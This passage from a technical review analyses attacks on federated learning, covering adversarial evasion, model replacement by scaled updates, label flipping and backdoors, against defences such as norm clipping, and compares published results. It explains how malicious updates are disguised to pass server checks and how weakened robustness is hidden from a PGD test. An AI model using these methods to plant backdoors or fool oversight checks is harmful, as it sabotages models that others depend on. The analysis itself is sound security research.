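The main obstacle for an attacker is that the shared classifier may be only one part of the system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, and few events reach the last one, where deep learning is most useful. An attacker has to get past all of them. A spammer with a copy of one classifier could test messages against it, but not against the rest of the system.

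A calculation with invented numbers shows how the conditions combine. Suppose a spammer joins a federation that trains a filter, and each of the following chances assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

- There is a 40% chance that the spammer can read a model close to the one victims use.
- There is a 90% chance that its messages reach that model.
- There is a 50% chance that an altered message keeps its content and passes the whole system.
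- There is a 20% chance that this pays better than ordinary spamming tricks.

The chance that all four conditions hold is

$$0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.036$$

or 3.6%. With 50 such spammers acting independently, the chance that at least one succeeds would be $1 - 0.964^{50}$, or about 84%. But they would not be independent, because they would all face the same software. If it keeps the model hidden from one of them, it probably keeps it hidden from all. Treating access as a single event for the whole group gives

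$$0.4 \times \left(1 - 0.91^{50}\right) \approx 0.40$$

where 0.91 is the chance that a spammer with access still fails. In a large federation, the risk to victims therefore depends mostly on whether the software hides the model. A low chance of success for each attacker offers little protection when there are many attackers.

#### Malware and intrusion detection

Malware authors control the whole file and have an obvious motive to evade detection. Gilmer and colleagues say that companies deploying statistical malware detectors often assume a determined attacker can fool them, and use the detectors to catch known types of malware or to help experts sort samples.

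Sun and colleagues extracted a malware detector from a phone app. The developer had left the model unencrypted but had encrypted the list of its more than a thousand input features. They recovered the list by inserting code into the app's decryption functions. The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. PGD needs a gradient, which decision trees do not provide, so an attacker would have to search by trial and error or use a surrogate model.

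Researchers are more sceptical about attacks on network intrusion detection systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical there because real attackers cannot read or query the model, and because the features are highly correlated and constrained. It considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the most practical attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews ignored how modern models change over time, and it regards such models as especially hard to attack.

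Several of these arguments are weaker if companies train a detector together. A malicious member, or an intruder in one member's network, can read the model and query it without anyone noticing. Retraining is also less of an obstacle to an attacker who receives every new version. The limits on network features still apply, and simple methods that need no model are still available.

#### Medical imaging between hospitals

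Hospitals that train a model together can normally read it. They also send scans as digital files, so a small change to a scan could reach another hospital intact unless that hospital's software compresses or resizes the image.

A motive is harder to find. A hospital has little to gain from misdiagnoses at another. An intruder who wanted to harm a patient would need to alter scans on their way to the victim's model, and anyone with that much access might also be able to change a written report or swap two patients' files.

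Fraud is more plausible. If an insurer uses the shared model to check whether a scan supports an expensive treatment, a clinic that profits from the treatment could alter healthy scans so that the model finds disease. The clinic already submits scans, so it can easily deliver the altered ones. It could instead submit a sick patient's scan under another name, but the insurer might notice that the anatomy doesn't match earlier images. An adversarial example would keep the right anatomy. It would fail if a doctor looked at the scan, because the patient would still look healthy, so the risk depends on whether the insurer lets the model decide alone.

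### Has anyone attacked a real system this way?

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved computing gradients.

They then studied a security company's deployed phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, it could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing samples, so experts had to review them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found evasion techniques known for decades.

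This is good evidence that simple tricks still work against modern detectors, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. An attacker who has the weights can keep adjusting a phishing page until the detector confidently accepts it, and that page would not appear among the uncertain samples. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

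*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, from May 2026, still relies on their work to say there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection. Neither work describes a client of a deployed federated system using its copy of the model against other clients. But their evidence comes from machine-learning systems in general, and the search of the incident database dates from 2022 or early 2023. The database can include only attacks that someone has recognised and reported.

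## What can the same client achieve by manipulating its update or its data?

An attacker who changes the shared model doesn't have to deliver an altered input to each victim, because the server sends the damaged model to everyone. A client can try this by altering the update it returns or the data it trains on, two of the four capabilities that Enthoven and Al-Ars listed. Either way, the main difficulty is that the server averages the client's contribution with everyone else's.

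### Model replacement

Suppose that 100 clients with equal weight take part in a round. Each starts from the shared model $w_t$, trains it, and ends with a model of its own. Call the difference between the two the client's update, $u_k$. Averaging the clients' models is the same as adding their average update to the shared model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{100} \sum_{k=1}^{100} u_k$$

The attacker has trained a model $X$ and wants it to become the next shared model. If it returns $X$, its update is $X - w_t$, which moves the average only a hundredth of the way towards $X$. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the shared model and 0.70 in $X$, the attacker raises it by only 0.002.

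Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker can cancel the dilution by multiplying its update by 100. The division by 100 then leaves exactly the change it wanted:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{100\,(X - w_t)}{100} + \frac{1}{100} \sum_{\text{honest}} u_k = X + \frac{1}{100} \sum_{\text{honest}} u_k$$

In the example, the attacker reports 20.50 for the weight, and the average is 0.70 plus the honest clients' contribution. This attack is called model replacement.

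When training is nearly finished, the honest clients' updates point in different directions and largely cancel. Earlier in training, most of them point the same way and move the model away from $X$. Model replacement therefore works best on a model that has almost converged.

A client whose share of the average is $1/\gamma$ has to multiply its update by $\gamma$, according to *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023), which uses this method to make a model easier to fool with adversarial examples. Under FedAvg, a client could instead increase its share by lying about how many examples it has. If 99 honest clients have 600 examples each and the attacker claims 5.94 million, the attacker gets 99% of the weight and hardly needs to multiply its update. The server can prevent this by capping the number of examples a client can claim.

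### What a limit on the size of updates does

Model replacement produces an enormous update, which suggests an obvious countermeasure. In norm clipping, the server sets a limit $\tau$ on the $\ell_2$ norm of each update and shortens any that exceeds it:

$$u \leftarrow u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|u\|_2}\right)$$

The server shortens any update whose norm exceeds its limit, without changing the update's direction. Suppose the change the attacker wants, $X - w_t$, has a norm of 2, and the server's limit is 1. The attacker multiplies its update by 100, giving it a norm of 200. The server shortens it to 1 and divides it by 100, the number of clients, so the update moves the shared model 0.01 towards $X$, or 0.5% of the way. Multiplying by 100 didn't help the attacker, because the server would have shortened the original update to the same length.

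The attacker would need 200 such contributions to reach $X$, even if honest clients did not push the model back. Ten malicious clients in the same round could move the model by 0.1.

A limit is only useful if honest updates fit under it. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found that accuracy was 86.6% with or without clipping in a federation of 1,000 clients with uneven CIFAR-10 data. Some stricter rules did much worse. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the others, reduced accuracy to 46.9%. Krum can also help an attacker, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues found. If the server picks the attacker's update, no other updates dilute it.

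Clipping limits how far an update can move the model, but not its direction. An attack that needs only a small change may therefore fit within the limit. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning and backdoors, notes that attackers can also adapt model replacement to limits on the norm or variance of updates. Staying within these limits reduces the attack's effect in each round.

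The server must also be able to measure the size of each update. With secure aggregation it sees only the sum of the updates, so it needs another way to check individual sizes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore argue that secure aggregation makes their attack easier. Chen and colleagues reply that more than half of the industrial platforms they examined (five of nine) don't offer secure aggregation. But three of those five offer homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation or both, which can also hide individual updates from the server.

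### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used model replacement to plant backdoors in an image classifier and a word predictor. For the image classifier, 100 clients held unevenly divided CIFAR-10 photographs, and the server selected ten clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label a car as a bird if it was green, had racing stripes, or was in front of a vertically striped wall.

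For each of these features, the attacker had between 9 and 27 photographs, which it mixed with 640 ordinary ones so that the model would still perform its normal task. It used a lower learning rate than the honest clients and trained for longer. It then multiplied its update by 100, because the server gave each update a weight of one hundredth even though only ten clients took part in each round.

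The word predictor was trained on posts from 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted it to finish a certain sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name. Both backdoors are semantic, so nobody has to alter an input to trigger them.

One malicious client raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% in a single round, without reducing accuracy on the main task. Backdoor accuracy then slowly declined. When the client trained on the backdoor examples but returned the result without scaling up its update, one round had no lasting effect.

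The researchers also tested attackers who controlled several clients and took part whenever the server happened to select them. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. For word prediction, model replacement with 0.01% of clients, about eight people, produced an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. To match this, data poisoning needed 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, according to its results. That is either 50 or 250 times as many clients as model replacement needed.

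Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. No honest client had photographs with the backdoor feature, and according to the paper, a backdoor fades faster when some do. The test for each image backdoor used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs, so a score near 100% doesn't show that the model would mislabel every green car.

#### How long does a backdoor last?

A client that attacks once needs its backdoor to survive until people use the model. In production systems, the model in training is different from the model that makes predictions on the device, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, so a backdoor that disappears before the next release does not harm users. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a weaker test, counting an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round.

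Even a weak word-prediction backdoor, triggered by a common sentence, remained effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors triggered by unusual sentences lasted longer. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, made up 94% of the word predictor's weights, and clients changed only the embeddings of words in their own data. So if few people use the words in the trigger, few updates from honest clients overwrite the attacker's changes.

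Image backdoors behaved less predictably. Their accuracy fell soon after the attack and then recovered. According to the researchers, the attacker had found a solution very close to the existing model, and honest clients, who took larger steps, first moved the model away from it and later back towards a region where the backdoor worked. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), a paper on defences, also warns that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish. It calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic than sending poisoned updates over many rounds.

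Several months after the first draft of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' paper appeared, Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a related attack, published in 2019, that increased the learning rate on the attacker's chosen examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who were describing a competing method, wrote that it made the model misclassify a single randomly picked image, worked only on small networks and faded unless the attacker took part in every round. The limit to a single image matters little to an attacker who wants a model to accept one particular file or face.

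#### Avoiding notice

A server that can see individual updates may look for unusual ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues evaded this check by training the attacker's model both to contain the backdoor and to produce an update similar to honest ones. This assumes that the attacker knows roughly how the server checks updates. They also argue that any such check has to be lenient, because federated learning is meant to learn from people with unusual data, whose honest updates are also unusual.

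The closer the attacker's disguised update has to stay to the honest ones, the less freedom the attacker has to change the model.

### Poisoning the data instead

A client can also influence the shared model by training on bad data, without changing the training software. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of training examples but not the inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a simple rule from earlier work. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, an example from class $y$ gets the label $9 - y$, so a 3 becomes a 6. The client then trains normally and returns an update that makes the shared model worse.

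Flipping more labels produces a larger update. A client could flip labels on far more data than it normally has, and Shejwalkar and colleagues allow it up to 100 times as much as the average client. They found that limiting how much data each client may contribute is a very effective defence.

The attacker can also plant a backdoor with an artificial trigger by adding a small pattern to some of its images and labeling them all "bird". Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with 5 altered images in every batch of 64. When the attacker only poisoned its data, the shared model classified patterned images as birds 10% of the time, which is no better than chance because a tenth of the images were birds. Model replacement successfully planted the same backdoor.

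#### Why poisoned data can't do more than a manipulated update

An attacker who controls the training software can write the update directly, or train on poisoned data and send the result. Such an attacker can therefore achieve anything that poisoning the data alone could.

The reverse isn't true, because some updates don't correspond to any data. Take a logistic-regression classifier whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. For an example $x$ with label $y$ (0 or 1), the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

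$$\nabla_w \ell = (p - y)\,x$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to class 1. Both factors lie between −1 and 1, so every entry of the gradient does too. With a learning rate of 0.1, a training step can't move any weight by more than 0.1, whatever the example shows. After 50 steps the limit is 5. An attacker who edits the update can report a change of 1,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues make the same point with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient is always 0 or 1.

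#### Why data poisoning still matters

Data poisoning needs much less access. It is the only attack compared here that a client can still carry out when its software is fully locked, because the app doesn't control what its user types or photographs.

Update manipulation requires at least as much access as evasion. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a client that can alter its update can always read the model too. A client that can perform model replacement could therefore also run PGD on its copy of the model.

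They estimate that an attacker might realistically poison the data of up to 0.1% of a large federation's clients, but could take over the software of no more than 0.01%. These figures come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones.

#### A label-flipping test with 40 clients

Kim and colleagues needed only one malicious client for their evasion experiments. In a separate test, they had ten of the 40 clients in their CIFAR-10 federation scramble their training labels, which reduced the accuracy of both FedAvg and FedEM on unaltered images.

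Models from federated adversarial training, in which clients also learn from adversarial examples they generate, withstood the scrambled labels better. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the training exposes a model to more abnormal data. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately from other effects of adversarial training, such as these models' lower starting accuracy.

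The attackers made up 25% of the federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% realistic for data poisoning among phones, but in a federation of four hospitals, a single attacker would make up 25%.

### How often does a malicious client get a turn?

A client can't affect the training in rounds when the server doesn't select it. Suppose a federation has 1,000,000 phones and the server picks 100 at random for each round. A given phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking part in a round. Its chance of taking part at least once in 2,000 rounds is

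$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.18$$

so most phones never contribute at all. This also limits evasion, because a phone that the server never selects may never receive a training copy of the model. But an attacker who wants to run PGD needs to receive a copy only once, at almost any time, and may be able to get one from the released app instead.

A backdoor requires better timing. If it lasts for 20 rounds, the server has to select the attacker in one of the last 20 rounds before the model's release. The chance of that is 0.2% for an attacker with one phone and about 18% for an attacker with 100 phones (0.01% of the federation).

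Norm clipping also makes repeated attacks much harder. With the earlier numbers, each malicious contribution moves the model by at most 0.01, and the attacker wants to move it by 2. The table shows how far different attackers could move the model in 2,000 rounds if honest clients never pushed it back.

| Malicious clients | Expected contributions | Furthest movement towards the attacker's model |
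|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,000,000 phones | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 100 of 1,000,000 phones | 20 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 of 1,000,000 phones | 200 | 2 (the whole distance) |
| 1 of 10 hospitals, all taking part | 2,000 | the whole distance after 20 rounds |

The hospital has an advantage because it takes part in every round and each of its updates counts for a tenth of the average instead of a hundredth.

Chen and colleagues use similar arithmetic to criticise experiments that guarantee the attacker a place in every round. They calculate that when the server selects ten of 100 clients for a round, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four selected. (The exact number is 69, because the server doesn't pick the same client twice.) But most of the attacks described here need far fewer than four selected clients.

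They also calculate that if the server selects 10% of clients each round, an attack lasting five rounds has only a 0.001% chance of happening. This is the chance that the server picks one particular client in five given consecutive rounds. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the server picks at least one of them in about 67% of rounds, and the chance that it does so in five given consecutive rounds is about 13%.

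### How much damage do attacks do under realistic conditions?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include two Google researchers, tested poisoning at a scale closer to that of real products. They simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. They studied untargeted attacks, which are meant to make the model less accurate for everybody.

Earlier studies of such attacks commonly let the attacker control 20–50% of the clients. The researchers point out that an attacker would have to buy that many phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of hacked ones, and then keep the malicious software working as the app changed. An attacker with that much control over other people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

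With plain averaging and no defence, the shared model had the following accuracy. FEMNIST consists of handwritten characters and Purchase of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Manipulated updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Clients that manipulated their updates did more damage than ten times as many clients that poisoned their data. In the largest simulated federation, 0.01% of clients would be three or four.

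Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even undefended federated learning is highly robust in practice. That fits the results for poisoned data, but not those for manipulated updates. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a fall in accuracy on FEMNIST from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service. That fall is smaller than the 10-point loss in the table. They argue that a malicious company could gain an advantage by causing such a fall in a competitor's model, and that the competitor would never know 85% had been possible.

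Their case for simple defences is much stronger. With norm clipping or another robust way of combining updates, attackers who controlled 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. That is 100 times the share of clients they think an attacker could realistically use to manipulate updates.

These results don't show how well clipping works against backdoors. An attacker who wants to reduce a model's accuracy on all inputs has to counteract the updates from every honest client. A backdoor affects only a few inputs, which honest clients may not have in their data, so a small change to the model may be enough to insert it, and honest updates do little to reverse it.

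For cross-silo federations, the researchers found data poisoning completely ineffective, even with plain averaging. They didn't consider update manipulation a major risk there, because the members have contracts with each other and professionals maintain their software. This reasoning addresses who would attack, not what an attack could do, and the contracts wouldn't bind an intruder who had broken into one hospital's servers.

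#### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

Chen and colleagues tested backdoors in 2026 on six datasets of images, text and tables. Their federation had 100 clients, of which 1–10% were malicious. In each round, the server picked ten clients at random and combined their updates using plain FedAvg, with no defence against poisoning.

They compared an ideal setting, where clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections, with a practical one, where all three varied. They also measured success by the average result over the last tenth of training instead of the usual final-round result, so an attack that happens to peak in the final round scores lower.

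In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the data:

- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still had high success rates.
- On Texas100, which contains hospital records, an attack that uses rare inputs as triggers remained effective, while three others did much worse at every share of malicious clients.
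- On Purchase100, which contains shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients did well at one particular share of malicious clients. The model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which would make the attack hard to hide.

Having more malicious clients didn't always make an attack more successful.

The setting still favored the attacker in how often a malicious client took part. A single malicious client among 100 would join about 200 of the 2,000 rounds of image training on average, while one phone among a million would join 0.2.

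The test was unfavourable to model replacement in another respect. Chen and colleagues decided that a realistic attacker wouldn't multiply its update, because doing so damages the model's ordinary accuracy and makes the attack easy to notice. However, model replacement depends on that multiplication. Their version of the attack was largely ineffective on Purchase100, but they don't give the factor they used, so this result can't show how strong the original attack would have been.

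They also disagree with Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who found that multiplying the update did not reduce ordinary accuracy. Both findings may be right, because the factor has to match the attacker's share of the average. If ten clients count equally and the attacker multiplies by 100 instead of 10, a weight that should have risen from 0.50 to 0.70 would rise to 2.50. A network with such errors in all its weights would probably stop working.

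### Stronger attacks and what they assume

Other recent papers report much worse results for defenders. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke 13 existing defences against backdoors in a federation of 20 clients. They needed at most four malicious clients, and sometimes only one.

One study sorts defences by how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones. If the distance is large, the server can recognise the update or limit its effect. If it is small, the server can remove the backdoor afterwards by briefly training the shared model on clean data. Each kind of defence leaves a range of distances uncovered, and the attacks were designed to fall within that range. When the researchers carefully combined the two kinds, the best versions withstood every attack tested. The combination requires the server to have its own clean data, about 1–4% of the total.

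Their attacker knows the defence and all its settings, and sees every honest client's update before sending its own. Chen and colleagues consider that kind of access impractical. A malicious client would have to wait for the slowest honest one, and might then miss the deadline for sending its own update. It would also need access to the other clients' updates, and an attacker who can read them all has perhaps broken into the server, where they could change the model directly.

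Like cryptographers, Fenaux and colleagues assume an almost all-knowing attacker, so that a system that survives will also survive weaker ones. They don't claim that such attackers are common. Because a real attacker would have less information, the success of their combined defence is good evidence that it would withstand real attacks, but the failure of the other 13 defences is weaker evidence that they would not.

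*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) studies an attacker with less information. The attacker uses a central machine to coordinate a group of malicious clients and adjust their updates to make the updates look harmless. The attacker knows which defence the server uses but can't see honest updates, so it estimates them from what its own clients would have sent if they had behaved honestly. Against a defence that tracks each client's past behaviour, the attack reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.62% to 9.22%, about the same as random guessing.

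A company that tests its model before release would notice such a collapse. The researchers also propose a method that detects the malicious clients and repairs the model, which restored accuracy to about 90% within a few rounds. The company would then mostly lose time, unless the attacker caused a smaller drop in accuracy that nobody noticed.

The studies reach such different conclusions largely because they give the attacker different opportunities.

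| Study | Clients | Malicious clients | What the attacker knows | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 100 or 83,293, with 10 or 100 selected per round | One client in one round | The shared model | Plain averaging | Backdoor accuracy of almost 100%, then a decline |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 1,000 to 34,000, with 25 to 50 selected | 1% | The shared model, if it manipulates updates | Norm clipping and similar rules | Less than 1% of accuracy lost in most settings |
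| Chen and colleagues | 100, with 10 selected | 1–10% | Its own clients' data and past updates | Plain averaging | Success varies widely with the data |
| Fenaux and colleagues | 20 | 5–20% | Every honest update and the defence | 13 existing defences | All 13 broken |
| Shaaban and colleagues | All take part in every round | A coordinated group | The defence | Several, including one that tracks clients' history | Accuracy falls from over 90% to below 10% |

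The study by Shejwalkar and colleagues most closely matches a federation of phones, at least for attacks that aim to make the model worse for everyone, because it selects clients at random and assumes that only a small share are malicious. The two studies with the strongest attacks leave out the main protection these federations have, which is that a malicious phone is seldom selected for a training round.

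A federation of 20 organisations lacks that protection. All of them normally take part in every round, and an intruder in one organisation's network controls 5% of the clients without hacking any phones. The intruder still wouldn't see the other members' updates, so the attacks by Fenaux and colleagues would probably work less well than in their tests. But with plain averaging and no limit on the size of updates, model replacement requires only the shared model and a rough idea of the intruder's share of the average.

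## Which route suits which goal, and can they be combined?

A client that can manipulate its update can also read the model, so it can choose between evasion and poisoning. The table compares the three attacks. Poisoning can either plant a backdoor or make the model less accurate in general, and some entries in the table depend on which of these the attacker wants.

| | Evasion | Update manipulation | Data poisoning |
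|---|---|---|---|
| Clients needed | One, and only to get the model | One may be enough in a small federation with plain averaging | Usually many more than update manipulation |
| When the attack acts | While the model is in use | During training, and for most backdoors again during use | During training, and for most backdoors again during use |
| What the server can observe | Nothing unusual | An altered update, unless encryption hides individual updates | An update that ordinary software computed from bad data |
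| Inputs affected | Only those the attacker alters | All inputs, or all that contain the trigger | All inputs, or all that contain the trigger |
| Does the effect outlast retraining? | Often, because the new model has similar weaknesses | It usually fades after the attacker stops, but some backdoors last | It usually fades unless the client keeps using the bad data |
| Must the attacker control an input at use time? | Yes | For most backdoors, but not for a general loss of accuracy | For most backdoors, but not for a general loss of accuracy |

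Evasion doesn't change the model's weights, so retraining has nothing to remove. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples from one federated ResNet50 fooled another 99.83% of the time on CIFAR-10. A federation that discards its model and trains a new one on the same data may therefore be just as exposed as before. A backdoor disappears if the federation retrains from scratch without the attacker, but further training of the same model may not remove it. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* reports that backdoors survive fine-tuning on clean data in federated meta-learning, where clients jointly train a starting model that each then adapts.

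### Three goals in one traffic-sign federation

Suppose 20 delivery companies, one of them malicious, use FedAvg to train a traffic-sign classifier for their vans. All of them take part in every round with equal weight, and the server averages their updates without checking them. The server tests each new version of the model on ordinary photographs before releasing it.

#### Misreading one sign once

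Evasion best suits an attacker who wants a rival's van to miss the stop sign at a particular junction. The attacker already has the model that the van runs and can privately test alterations on photographs of that sign. This leaves nothing for the server to detect, and the vans read every other sign as before. The main difficulty is that the alteration has to work on a moving camera, and covering the sign would be easier.

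The attacker could instead plant a backdoor that a certain sticker triggers, but it would still have to put the sticker on the sign. It would also have to change the model in all 20 fleets to attack one junction, and the server could detect the suspicious update. A backdoor might be worthwhile if no alteration of the sign reliably fools a model without one, because the attacker can choose a simple trigger and train the model to recognise it from many angles.

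#### Misreading every stop sign

With evasion, the attacker would have to alter every stop sign on the fleets' routes, whereas poisoning can change how the model treats all stop signs without altering any of them.

If the malicious company labelled its stop signs as priority-road signs and trained normally, the attack would probably fail, because the company supplies only a twentieth of the average and the other 19 keep training on correctly labelled stop signs. Update manipulation suits this goal better, because model replacement cancels the dilution from averaging. The attacker would have to do this shortly before a release, because the honest companies' training would soon correct the model.

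The server's tests are then the main obstacle. If 2% of the test photographs show stop signs, misreading all of them lowers overall accuracy by at most two percentage points. The server might not detect a drop that small, but it would detect the attack if it checked each class separately, because accuracy on stop signs would be close to zero.

A narrower backdoor would be harder to find. For example, natural snowfall could be the trigger, so that the model misreads only stop signs with snow on them. A test set of summer photographs would not reveal this backdoor, but the attacker would have given up most of its original goal. As a backdoor affects more inputs, more of the honest clients' training data contradict it and more test images can expose it.

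#### Making the classifier worse in general

Evasion can't reduce the shared model's accuracy on inputs that the attacker doesn't touch. Data poisoning is also a weak choice for reducing accuracy. *XFED* (2026), a paper on update manipulation, describes it as only minimally effective, and Shejwalkar and colleagues found it completely ineffective in cross-silo federations.

The remaining route is update manipulation. With plain averaging and no limit on the size of updates, one company could ruin the classifier in a single round, but the server would detect the collapse in its tests and restore the previous version. A loss of two or three points might go unnoticed but would do less damage. The attacker's own vans would also receive the damaged model, unless the company kept an earlier copy.

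### Does poisoning dominate?

Enthoven and Al-Ars call poisoning the shared model trivial and evasion of limited practical use. For two of the three goals above, poisoning is the better choice, because the attacker wants wrong answers on inputs that it never touches. When the attacker supplies the input, poisoning has much less of an advantage. Most backdoors, unlike untargeted poisoning, need a triggered input at use time, so they share evasion's problem of getting that input to the model.

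Let $e$ be the chance that an adversarial example fools the model if it arrives intact, and $d_e$ the chance that it does arrive intact. Let $b$ and $d_b$ be the same chances for a triggered input once the backdoor is in place. A backdoor attacker must also plant the backdoor and have it survive until release, which happens with probability $p$. The backdoor is the better choice for a single attempt only if

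$$p \, d_b \, b > d_e \, e$$

If both inputs are equally easy to deliver, this reduces to $p\,b > e$. When the attacker can read an undefended model, $e$ is close to 1, so a backdoor can do little better.

A backdoor can succeed more often than evasion if its trigger is much easier to deliver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subtle alteration used for evasion survives a van's camera 30% of the time, the bold sticker that triggers the backdoor survives 80% of the time, and the attacker has a 50% chance of planting the backdoor. If both attacks always work once these conditions are met, the backdoor succeeds 40% of the time and evasion 30%. Against a spam filter that receives text exactly as the sender wrote it, both would arrive intact, so evasion would succeed 100% of the time and the backdoor 50%.

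A backdoor can also be the better choice if a defence has reduced $e$. Once the backdoor is in place, accomplices can use it without having the model or knowing how to compute anything.

#### A measured traffic-sign backdoor

In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested a backdoor on German traffic signs. Their attacker can only present inputs to the finished system, as in evasion. The trigger is a small blue cap above a stop sign, which an attacker could in principle attach to a real sign.

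Eight clients with 500 images each took part in every round, and two of them were malicious. Each malicious client had 100 images of stop signs with caps, labelled as another sign. The attack, called SABLE, trained the model to represent signs with and without a cap differently, while keeping each malicious update close to the shared model. The researchers compared SABLE with a simpler backdoor that used neither technique and did not scale up its updates.

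The experiments also varied how the server combined updates. The methods were trimmed mean, which discards extreme values of each weight; MultiKrum, which keeps the updates closest to the others; and two backdoor defences, FLAME and FilterFL.

| Server's method | Accuracy with honest clients only | Accuracy under SABLE | Success of SABLE | Success of simpler backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 96.8% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
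| Trimmed mean | 96.1% | 96.6% | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| MultiKrum | 96.3% | 92.5% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| FLAME | 94.0% | 96.7% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| FilterFL | 78.9% | 72.9% | 90.0% | 89.8% |

SABLE's extra techniques made a large difference only against MultiKrum. The simpler backdoor was enough against the other methods, even without scaling. A single unscaled update had no lasting effect in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, but in SABLE's experiment a quarter of the clients were malicious and contributed in every round. One malicious company in 20 would have far less influence.

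These figures measure how well the backdoor works once an image reaches the model. The researchers used image-editing software to add the caps to both the training and test photographs, so the results do not show how often a real cap would work when filmed by a moving camera.

Herath and colleagues' other task avoids the delivery problem. The model identified people's hair colour, and the trigger, a pair of sunglasses, made it answer "black". With plain averaging, the attack succeeded 81.3% of the time on one network and 91.7% on another. People who wear sunglasses would set off the backdoor without the attacker's help. But the attacker could not control who did so, and a tester with enough photographs of people in sunglasses might notice the backdoor.

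### Poisoning that weakens adversarial training

Adversarial training in the federation makes evasion harder. A malicious client can respond by interfering with that training and then attacking the weakened model with adversarial examples. The client could make the model less robust for everyone, but a server that tests robustness would detect this. The client could also try to leave a weakness that the server's tests miss.

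Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, studied the second possibility. The server tests each new model with PGD, and the attacker wants the model to pass. They tried two methods:

- *Distillation:* The attacker trains the model so that its outputs become extreme and the gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and fails, even though adversarial examples still exist. The attacker knows how the gradient disappeared and can recover it.
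- *A faint backdoor:* The trigger is a pattern of vertical stripes, fainter than the changes that adversarial training is meant to withstand.

The experiment only makes sense if the trigger is faint, because an attacker who can make changes that the training did not cover, such as adding a large patch, may not need to poison anything.

The table compares the two tampered models with an honestly trained one. The last column gives the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the server can prove that no small change alters the answer. A small change was at most 0.1 per pixel for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 1/255 for CIFAR-10.

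| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy in the server's PGD test | Provably correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Honest | 98.78% | 92.03% | 91.4% |
| MNIST | Distilled | 97.23% | 95.22% | 0% |
| MNIST | Backdoored | 98.81% | 94.10% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | 72.71% | 40.24% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distilled | 78.35% | 44.17% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoored | 74.70% | 32.47% | 41.0% |

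Three of the four tampered models looked more robust than the honest one in the PGD test, the exception being the backdoored CIFAR-10 model. The server in this study rejects a model if any accuracy score falls below 90% of its previous value, so it would probably have rejected this one even without proofs.

The proofs clearly exposed the other three. A server might also detect the distilled models with less effort, because distillation does not protect against adversarial examples computed on a different model.

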